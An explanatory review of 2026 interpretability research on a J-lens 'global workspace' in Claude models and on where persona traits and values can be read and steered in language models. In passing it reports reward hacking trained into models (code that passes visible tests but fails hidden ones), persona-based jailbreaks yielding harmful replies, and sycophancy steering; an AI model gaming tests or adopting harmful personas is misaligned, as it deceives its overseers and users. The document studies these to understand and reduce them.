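The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix $I$, which leaves the stream unchanged, and ignores the sum. The J-lens includes the average response of the later layers and counts effects on later positions. Anthropic published invited comments from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the experts, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to counting effects on later positions.

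Averaging over many prompts separates a direction's general meaning from its effect on a particular prompt. Suppose adding one unit of a direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 on every prompt. It also raises the score of "eight" by 5, but only on the 10 prompts in 1,000 that contain a question about legs. The average effects are 1 for "spider" and 0.05 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

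The tuned lens also corrects for later layers, but it is trained to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer too early. On a question that requires identifying Mars before reaching the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the model's depth onwards. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens found these concepts most often on every set, though on two sets it did only modestly better than the logit lens.

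### The J-space

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more of these vectors than dimensions in the stream, so with enough of them one can usually build any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of points that a few J-lens vectors $v_i$ can build with weights that are not negative:

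$$x = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k.$$

The value of $k$ is usually 25 or less. In a plane with five vectors and $k = 1$, the J-space would be five rays from the origin, and most points of the plane would lie on none of them. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder lies outside. The same dimensions of the stream carry both this component and everything else, so the J-space is not a separate part of the network.

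### Does the model use what the lens shows?

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the stream's "spider" component for an "ant" component at every position, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer fitting the new concept 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

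Swapping the concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer directly, so the model seems to use the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. If the concept swap had worked only because the vector for "ant" contains a little of "6", both swaps would have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the stream. They built a second representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average for all concepts. The J-space component made up about 10 to 15 percent of this representation's variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 percent, but on only 6 percent when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their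 original values. Most of the remainder's effect must therefore have come from later layers that wrote the new concept back into the J-space.

A workspace should also make one concept available for many purposes. After the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in the same way on several prompts, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, swaps of countries worked in 42 of 48 trials and swaps of numbers in none. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them along directions that don't match the vectors for the number words.

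Some uses of a concept didn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the language's name in the J-space with another, such as "Spanish" with "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the language in a form that the swap doesn't change, and it uses that form to write.

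### Three ranges of layers

Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace between about layers 38 and 92 (they number layers by percentage of depth), which covers 14 of the 25 layers they sampled. This "middle" spans more than half the network and includes depths that other researchers would call late, such as 85 percent, where Lad and colleagues found the most prediction neurons in much smaller models.

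The researchers call the layers before the workspace "sensory" and those after it "motor". They first compared the J-lens vectors of different layers using CKA, which here measures whether the same pairs of words are similar at both layers. The layers formed an early block, a long middle block and a small late block. The researchers warn that sampling only 25 layers makes the borders look sharper than they are, and the transition is more gradual in some models.

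Other measurements changed at similar depths. One of them, excess kurtosis, shows whether a few words stand out from the rest. For lens scores $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4} - 3,$$

which is 0 for a normal bell curve and large when a few scores are far above the others.

| Measure | Before about 38 | About 38 to 92 | Last few layers |
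|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top words include the model's next token | almost never | slowly more often | much more often |
| Excess kurtosis of the lens scores | near 0 | high | falls |
| How often nearby positions share the same top word | near chance | well above chance | falls towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors fill | small | large | larger still |

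In the middle layers, the lens picks out a few words clearly. These words tend to persist from token to token, and most of them are not the word the model is about to produce. But all these measurements use the lens, so a fault in the lens could create the pattern.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore added a test that doesn't need it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$, and increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from pure $B$ towards pure $A$:

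$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\big(x(\alpha)-x(0)\big)\cdot\big(x(1)-x(0)\big)}{\lVert x(1)-x(0)\rVert^2}.$$

The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, $s$ rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, so a mixture with 30 percent of country $A$ would score about 0.3. From about layer 38, $s$ stayed near 0 until $\alpha$ reached a threshold, then jumped to near 1. Even for the most ambiguous mixtures, the activation in most trials was close to the activation for one country or the other.

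This is independent evidence that something changes about a third of the way up, although the change is gradual. The range of $\alpha$ over which $s$ switched from one country to the other shrank steeply between layers 21 and 42. The test doesn't show that this change is the start of a workspace. A model receives only whole tokens during training, so its layers may pull an unfamiliar mixture towards the nearest familiar token, with each layer adding to the effect of the last. The test also provides no evidence for the upper border at 92, because the switch stayed sharp up to the top layer. That border depends on the lens measurements, and Gurnee and colleagues admit they have no principled definition of what separates workspace from motor representations.

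Layers within the workspace also differ. In one experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France without naming it. The model was then told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it at layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid the word. The lower part of the workspace seems to hold the concept in a form the model can use to suppress a word, while the upper part seems closer to the intention to say it.

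Arithmetic shows a similar pattern. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens showed 21 at around layer 71 of Opus 4.5, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. All three results appeared in the last third of the layers. Patching with average activations, a test that didn't use the lens, changed the answer at the same depths. The lens may miss part of the calculation. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the J-lens vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, which suggests the model does the first addition outside the J-space.

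### How much the workspace holds

Gurnee and colleagues estimated the workspace's capacity by rebuilding activations from J-lens vectors, adding vectors until another one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. The typical number of vectors was near zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the workspace. These vectors never accounted for more than 10 percent of the activations' variance beyond what the same number of random vectors would explain.

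The swaps show that a small share of the variance doesn't imply a small role in computation. Several active vectors can also express roughly one topic, so 25 active vectors don't amount to 25 separate ideas. After the single word "shark", for example, the lens listed "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean".

To get a better idea of the limit, the researchers had the model read a list of 80 words and checked at each comma which words were in the lens's top 25 at one or more workspace layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far appeared, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't read yet. The workspace seems to represent the category, which the lens shows as its members. When the list changed to a new category,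 the old words disappeared within a few tokens.

Some tasks also competed for space. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on two things. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, were present at the same tokens about as often as expected by chance, but a concept and a silent calculation rarely were. Where one was present, the other was present 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent expected by chance. The result of the calculation still appeared somewhere in the copied sentence in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent when the model had no second task.

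### What the model can do without it

If the workspace supports multi-step reasoning, suppressing it should damage that reasoning and leave simpler abilities intact. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, using wider bands for stronger suppression. They kept the vectors for any word among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they would not simply prevent the model from saying its answer. They ran 14 tests on Sonnet 4.5 and used the intact Haiku 4.5 for comparison.

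| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost unaffected, even by the strongest version | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | Questions with two linked facts, trivia questions, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |
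| More robust with written reasoning than without it | Grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), which count as two tests |

Accuracy on questions with two linked facts fell almost to zero. On ordinary text, the model's top prediction usually stayed the same. When it changed, the original prediction had often depended on something the model had inferred, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The damaged model then wrote a fluent but more generic continuation.

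"Reasoning" may not be the right word for what the damaged model lost. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. But the model did badly on trivia questions, which test factual recall, and well on MMLU, which also tests a lot of knowledge. One difference is that MMLU supplies the possible answers. In all five tasks the model could still do, it only has to choose a label, an option or a piece of text from the prompt. Most of the tasks it failed require it to produce content that the prompt doesn't contain. Ablation could also damage this kind of writing directly, because the researchers protected only the likely next tokens, and a translation or a sonnet may need other words a few tokens later.

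The maths problems show that answer length does not fully explain the ablation's effect. The ablation harmed written solutions less than direct answers, even though written solutions are much longer. Since written results return to the model as input, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that written reasoning partly replaces the internal workspace.

### Are the early layers empty?

The absence of words in the first third of the layers could reflect how Claude works or a failure of the lens. The lens uses an average Jacobian, a linear approximation to everything between one layer and the end of the model, and this approximation leaves out more at earlier layers. The J-lens vectors at early layers also collapse into a small part of the residual stream, which leaves many words barely distinguishable. Gurnee and colleagues leave both explanations open.

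Early layers hold some information about concepts, as Bogdan and, separately, Weng and colleagues showed by probing other models. So the claim about Claude can only be that early layers don't yet represent concepts in a form that tends to make the model say the corresponding words.

A later version of the lens, the R-lens, aims to be more faithful at early layers. It replaces ordinary derivatives with layerwise relevance propagation, a different set of rules for tracing an output back through the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further version from October 2026, the J++ lens. They found that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which spoil the average. The J++ lens therefore sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve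 to discard the bad clusters. It also uses the R-lens's rules and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

That makes some of the original lens's blank or confusing results look like noise, but it doesn't settle where the workspace begins, because a lens can improve within the workspace without revealing anything below it. Repeating the kurtosis and persistence measurements with the J++ lens would be more informative. If the onset stayed at about 38 percent, it would be less likely to be an artefact. If it moved down, the border would partly reflect the quality of the lens.

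### Concepts without a word of their own

The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which is a property of which.

Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" to cover longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that stop just before the word would appear and averaged the activations at the end. With $\mu_w$ as this average, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as the mean and covariance over all the passages, and $\lambda$ as a small constant that stabilises the calculation, the vector for word $w$ is

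$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

The template for a word $w$ points in the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to say $w$ from other contexts. The J-lens became much worse as words grew from one token to four, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer to a question about the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". But the template lens is closer to the tuned lens and, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows answers too early, so it can't replace the J-lens for finding how deep in the model each step happens.

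### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. Their theory predicts specialised neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its neurons with all other processing. Loops between brain regions sustain human thoughts, while information in a transformer passes through the layers only once per token. They also thought a capacity of 25 concepts seemed high, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four.

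They also objected that a first draft of the Anthropic paper didn't show "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The mixed-embedding test, the word lists and the experiment with two simultaneous tasks partly address their concerns, but they still consider it unclear whether Claude's limits resemble human ones. As for the missing loops, they suggest that successive layers could play the role of successive moments in time, and that the text the model writes is fed back to it as input.

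Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness question whether Claude has a single workspace. In their commentary, they accept that it has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use in reasoning. But a workspace would also need something that unites these representations, such as shared mechanisms that control what enters and where it goes. Otherwise, some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with writing, with little connection between the two. The wide influence of J-lens vectors doesn't rule this out, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the output, and such directions are likely to have large effects inside the model too.

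Whether the workspace is a single mechanism matters for the question of location, because a single mechanism could have a place in the stack, while separate mechanisms might only happen to overlap there. The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues removed the 1 percent of workspace heads that copy J-lens vectors between positions most strongly and faithfully. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. At the most affected layers, 67 percent of the lens's top 25 words remained, compared with 86 percent in the control. When they inserted a concept and asked the model to report it, removing the copying heads reduced the success rate from 54 to 9 percent, while removing random heads did not lower it. Butlin and colleagues find this encouraging but inconclusive, because heads that each carry only a part of the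 J-space could produce the same averages.

### Earlier findings and a test on an open model

Parts of this picture were already known. The logit lens captures much of the same structure in later layers, and Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which Li and colleagues used it to find the intermediate step of two-step questions in the middle layers and to change the answer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found another middle region, the "synergistic core", and likewise compared it to a global workspace. Nanda had suspected that models keep intermediate results in a shared format, because any circuit that needs a concept such as "basketball" can then read it from the same direction. The new paper adds a better tool and much more causal evidence. Nanda finds the evidence for such a shared space convincing but doubts that all the details will hold in other models.

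Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outsiders have to test the claims on other models. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia did so on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a J-lens computed from only 25 texts. Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Instructing the model to think about a concept was moderately successful in making the concept appear in the lens, and tests on multilingual prompts and typing errors also worked.

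The results on reasoning were less favourable. In two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the test couldn't show that the model used the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved pairs with closely related directions, such as France and Paris. The experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was weaker.

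The three ranges of layers were also less distinct in Qwen. The CKA comparison showed four or five overlapping bands, two or three of which seemed to make up the workspace. Different models may therefore share a region where they can put concepts into words, but the evidence for a clean division into three is much weaker outside Claude.

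## Where can a model's persona and values be read and steered?

The J-lens finds concepts that a model could express in a single word. Character traits are harder to find this way, because a flattering reply rarely contains the word "flattery". Researchers instead compare replies that show a trait with replies that don't. The comparison gives a persona direction, a direction in the residual stream that tracks a trait or role the model is expressing. Each layer has its own version of the direction, so researchers have to choose which layers to read it from and which layers to steer.

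### Extracting a persona direction

Chen and colleagues introduced the usual method in 2025. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as starting with five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message). One prompt in each pair asks for a trait, such as "evil", and the other discourages it. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts. For "evil", one question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. A second language model scores how strongly each reply shows the trait, and researchers often discard replies that don't match their system prompt.

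They then average the residual stream over the tokens of each reply and subtract one group's mean from the other's. With $D^+$ as the replies that show the trait and $D^-$ as those that don't, the direction at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{r \in D^+} \bar{x}_\ell(r) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{r \in D^-} \bar{x}_\ell(r).$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share, such as the topic of wallets. It keeps every difference between them, so if the evil replies are also blunter, the direction partly tracks bluntness. Researchers read the trait in a new reply by measuring how far its activations lie along $v_\ell$, and they steer the model by adding a multiple of $v_\ell$ to the residual stream.

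### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (January 2026) extended the method from single traits to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 replies. They averaged the activations for each role at the middle layer, which they had chosen in advance, and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

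The leading direction was very similar in all three models, with fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The models' default persona, the helpful assistant, was almost at the consultant end of this direction but well inside the range of the roles on the next nine. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation in default replies minus the average activation over all fully played roles.

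They computed this axis at every layer and compared it with the leading direction there. The cosine similarity was above 0.60 at all layers and above 0.71 at the middle one. This is a strong match, since two random directions in spaces with so many dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. But at a similarity of 0.60, only 36 percent of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Because the match holds at every layer, it gives little reason to place the persona at any particular depth.

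Steering the models along the axis at a middle layer changed their behaviour. Steering away from the Assistant end made them more likely to fully adopt an assigned role. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still introduced itself as Qwen, but after steering it claimed to be a software developer called Alex Carter. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant end made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that asked them to play a harmful character. Without steering, these jailbreaks produced harmful replies 65 to 89 percent of the time.

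The axis measures similarity to the Assistant rather than goodness. The roles "angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more likely to answer a harmful question in the next turn. Across all roles, position on the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model). Position also changed quickly within a conversation, and the content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the next reply's position. A model's position on the axis therefore describes the character it is playing at the moment, which may differ from how it tends to behave in other conversations.

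Lu and colleagues also found signs of the axis in base models. When they ran the base version of Gemma on replies written by the post-trained version, the main directions were nearly identical to the post-trained model's. This is limited evidence, because the replies were already in character, and the base model could represent their style without being disposed to write that way. Steering gives better evidence. When the researchers added the axis from post-trained models to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, the models' completions of sentences such as "My job is to" described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis seems to build on helpful human characters that the model learned from ordinary text.

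### Reading in the middle, stabilising higher up

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models in their default persona with a method called activation capping. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest position they allow, they change the stream by

$$x \leftarrow x - v \cdot \min(x \cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

With $\tau = 10$, the method moves a stream at position 4 up to 10 but leaves one at position 12 unchanged. Unlike ordinary steering, it does not change replies while they are within the normal range.

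Capping helped only when the researchers applied it at several neighbouring layers, probably because the stream is additive and layers above a single cap can push it away from the Assistant again. The researchers tried bands of different widths and depths to find the best trade-off between reducing harmful replies and preserving benchmark scores. The best bands were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen (72 to 83 percent of depth) and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama (70 to 89 percent). Capping at these layers reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering the benchmark scores overall.

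The intervention worked best in layers well above the one the researchers had used to analyse the persona. But the search also favoured bands that did little damage to other abilities, so this doesn't mean that the persona is located in the upper layers. Csordás and colleagues found that later computations depend less on layers in the upper half of a similar Llama model, so capping there may simply disturb the model less.

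### Which components write a style into the stream?

A persona direction found in the residual stream at one layer may come from a much earlier layer. Izawa and colleagues therefore extracted separate directions from each layer's attention output and MLP output. They studied six traits, including evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and humour, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

In the residual stream, the direction for a trait changed gradually through the lower layers, turned sharply at one attention output and then stayed nearly constant up to the last layer. The turn came at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen (71 percent of depth) and layer 14 of 32 in Llama (44 percent). When the researchers amplified the trait's direction in one output at a time, only these attention outputs made the trait much stronger, except for hallucination in Qwen, where the effective output was at layer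 19. Amplifying MLP outputs had little effect at any layer. Within each of the two attention outputs, three heads accounted for most of the direction across all the traits. Steering only these heads produced the traits and kept the text more coherent than steering the whole stream did.

This location is much more precise than a layer of the residual stream, but the comparison between components was not entirely even. The researchers multiplied each component's own direction by the same number, so components that normally contribute little to a trait were also steered less. The experiment therefore identifies the components that already contribute most, and others might have had an effect if steered equally strongly.

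It is also unclear whether these heads produce the trait or carry it over from earlier tokens. The replies used for extraction were generated with a system prompt that asked for the trait, and the heads may pass that instruction to the reply. If so, the trait should be readable in lower layers at the system prompt's tokens, much as Yang and colleagues found abstract roles at earlier positions before they appeared at the end of the prompt.

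The best layer for steering the stream can also differ from the layer where a trait enters it. Chen and colleagues searched every fourth layer and found that steering for hallucination in Qwen worked best at layer 16, three layers before the attention output that Izawa and colleagues identified. Steering at layer 16 can presumably change what attention adds to the stream at layer 19.

Izawa and colleagues also found that common benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does. For every trait except hallucination, scores on MMLU changed by no more than half a percent, even at steering strengths that made the models' ordinary replies incoherent. Lu and colleagues' tests are less likely to miss this damage because they included maths problems with written solutions, which incoherent text would probably spoil.

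### Removing a learned behaviour

Researchers usually derive persona directions from behaviour that a prompt has requested. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead studied behaviour that models had acquired through further training. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B under different system prompts, each copy to show one of four behaviours. These included reward hacking (here, writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones) and mentioning goblins in replies to unrelated questions.

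For these two behaviours, the researchers used activation patching to find where in the stream they could remove the learned behaviour. They ran a trained model but replaced its activations at one layer with those from the same model before this training. The behaviour fell most when they patched a middle layer, and they based their main comparison on layers 11 to 19. Those layers lie 31 to 53 percent of the way through Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, and 34 to 59 percent of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32.

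The effect also depended on where in the text activations were replaced. In models that showed the behaviour only under the system prompt they had been trained with, replacing activations at the tokens of that prompt had the larger effect. In models that showed it under many prompts, the activations at the fixed tokens that open every assistant turn mattered more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these tokens carry the influence of a default persona shared by all contexts.

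This is direct evidence that the learned behaviour depends on the middle layers' state at particular positions, but it doesn't show which layers' weights changed during training.

### The best layer depends on the trait and the rule

The best layer for steering seems to vary between traits in the same model, which suggests that traits don't share a fixed location. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits, steering with each at five layers. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the best layer was most often 20 (56 percent of depth), followed by 25 (69 percent). In gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers, it was most often 15 (63 percent). They conclude that there is "no universal best layer". The test can't distinguish small differences between traits because it covered only five layers, and some of the effects may not be specific to the trait because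 it included no random directions for comparison.

The method also works worst for the traits most typical of a model. Zeng and colleagues called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, including "collaborative" and "ethical", were natural in both models. If every layer produces almost the same small gain, it matters little which layer produces the largest. The largest gains came from traits that the models rarely show by default, such as exaggeration and sycophancy.

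Subtracting a direction may be more informative than adding it for these default traits. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered a model along directions for opposite ends of the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology. The model scored 93.5 for "dependable" without steering and 92.7 with the direction added at double strength, but subtracting the direction at normal strength lowered the score to 68.9. Repeating the subtraction at one layer at a time would show where the default trait is easiest to weaken. The score for "self-interested" was also hard to raise, but for a different reason. It rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 at double strength, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

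Extracting a direction sometimes fails. Zeng and colleagues could not compute an evil direction from the post-trained gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write evil replies. They instead extracted one from a version trained to be amoral and added it to the original model, whose evil score then reached about 62 at layer 14. The original model could evidently respond to a direction that the usual method could not find in it.

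The rule for choosing the best layer matters too. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, steered sycophancy at every layer of three models. The models read a person's opinions and then chose between two answers, one of which agreed with that person. If $P_0$ is the normal probability of the sycophantic answer and $P_{\ell,\alpha}$ is its probability after steering layer $\ell$ with strength $\alpha$, the score of a layer is

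$$R_\ell = \max_{\alpha > 0}\big[\text{logit}\,P_{\ell,\alpha} - \text{logit}\,P_0\big] + \max_{\alpha < 0}\big[\text{logit}\,P_0 - \text{logit}\,P_{\ell,\alpha}\big],$$

where $\text{logit}\,P = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$. If steering can move a probability of 80 percent up to 90 and down to 50, for example, the score is $0.81 + 1.39 = 2.20$.

The researchers counted a setting only if the model still gave the two valid answers at least half as much total probability as before. Under this rule, the best layer was layer 15 of 36 in SmolLM3 3B, layer 13 of 32 in OLMo 3 7B and layer 12 of 32 in Tülu 3 8B. Without the rule, the strongest effects were around layer 20 in all three models.

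Those stronger effects were suspect because steering in either direction tended to make the answers less sycophantic. When steered strongly, the models answered "Agree" almost regardless of the question, even when the person's opinion called for "Disagree". The direction therefore contains some general agreement as well as sycophancy. But the stricter rule chose layer 13 for OLMo, where steering towards sycophancy barely changed its replies to open questions, while layer 15 worked better.

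### How wide is the middle?

The table lists the layers these studies identified. Counting layers from 0 or from 1 changes the relative depth by a few percentage points at most.

| Study | Model | Trait | Method | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B | Goblin mentions, reward hacking | Patching the stream | 11–19 of 36 or 32 | 31–53% or 34–59% |
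| Yang and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | Sycophancy | Steering, strict rule | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Yang and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | Sycophancy | Steering, strict rule | 13 of 32 | 41% |
| Yang and colleagues | SmolLM3 3B | Sycophancy | Steering, strict rule | 15 of 36 | 42% |
| Yang and colleagues | All three | Sycophancy | Steering, strongest effect | about 20 | 56–63% |
| Izawa and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Six traits | Steering attention outputs | 14 of 32 | 44% |
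| Izawa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Five traits | Steering attention outputs | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Izawa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | Steering attention outputs | 19 of 28 | 68% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Most common of 53 traits | Steering the stream | 20 of 36 | 56% |
| Zeng and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Most common of 52 traits | Steering the stream | 15 of 24 | 63% |
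| Lu and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B | Assistant persona | Capping the stream | 46–53 of 64 | 72–83% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Assistant persona | Capping the stream | 56–71 of 80 | 70–89% |

The results run from 31 to 89 percent of depth. Zhao and colleagues call the layers at the lower end of this range "middle", and Lu and colleagues call those at the upper end "middle to late". If "middle" covers the whole range, saying that persona is in the middle layers rules out little more than the lowest third and the last few layers. Differences between models explain only part of the range. In Tülu 3 8B, a further-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer for sycophancy alone is at 38 or about 63 percent of depth, depending on the rule used to choose it.

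Middle layers would have some advantage for steering even if a trait had no particular location. Early layers represent little of the text's meaning, so a contrast between two groups of replies mostly reflects their words. If the model is steered near the top, few layers remain to process the change. The best layer is a compromise between these limits, and it also depends on how researchers weigh the strength of the trait against damage to the generated text.

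### Persona directions early in pretraining

Persona directions form long before a model becomes an assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for four traits from 17 stages of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining, when the model was learning only to predict text. Because a base model doesn't follow system prompts reliably, they described a character named Alex and let the model continue the story.

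Researchers could extract directions that steer a model's traits after only 0.22 percent of pretraining. The directions may have existed even sooner, but extracting them requires coherent text written in character, which earlier checkpoints couldn't produce. Steering towards "evil" reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour was still barely steerable at the end of pretraining. Directions from early pretraining also steered the finished assistant, so post-training had not replaced them with new ones.

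The early directions still differed greatly from the one at the end of pretraining, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding a vector of length 1 along such a direction moves the residual stream by 0.3 along the final direction, so a vector about three times as long would move it as far as a vector of length 1 along the final direction itself. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that researchers have found exactly the direction the model uses.

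Moskvoretskii and colleagues fixed the layer for each trait in advance, at 16 or 20 of 32, so their results show when the directions appear but not whether they first appear at a different depth. Extracting the directions from every layer in the early stages would answer that question.

### Representing a value and acting on it

A model can represent that the sentence "The clerk took money from the till" is about dishonesty without becoming any more or less honest. Experiments on values therefore need to distinguish between the topic of a text, the model's own judgement, and the model's behaviour.

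Many of them use moral foundations theory from psychology, which traces moral judgements to several concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added liberty and trained a probe for each of the six concerns at every layer of OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer base model. Each probe had to distinguish sentences that involve its concern from similar neutral sentences.

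They succeeded from the first layer to the last, with accuracies of 87.5 to 100 percent. Each test used only about 16 sentences, though, and a perfect score on so few is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79 percent. The directions for the six concerns were also about equally similar to one another at every depth, with an average cosine similarity of 0.22 to 0.27, compared with 0.01 for six unrelated concepts such as tense and number. By these measures, moral content is not concentrated at any particular depth in this model.

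Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes to distinguish neutral sentences from dilemmas that set two concerns against each other, and concluded that the model represents the moral tension itself and not a finished judgement. But the probes didn't test which side the model would take, so they can't show whether it had reached a judgement.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for five moral foundations in 14 models and steered with them as the models filled in a questionnaire about moral views. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily as expected when the steering strength increased. Steering also changed answers about political ideology as research on people would predict.

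Yu and colleagues found no common depth for these values. For four of the models, they compared the directions with features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler parts. In both the base and the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the directions matched individual features best at layers 15 to 19 of 32, or 47 to 59 percent of depth. The best matches were in early and late layers in Qwen2.5-7B, and in the final layers in a larger Qwen3 model. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so some of this variation may come from differences in autoencoder quality.

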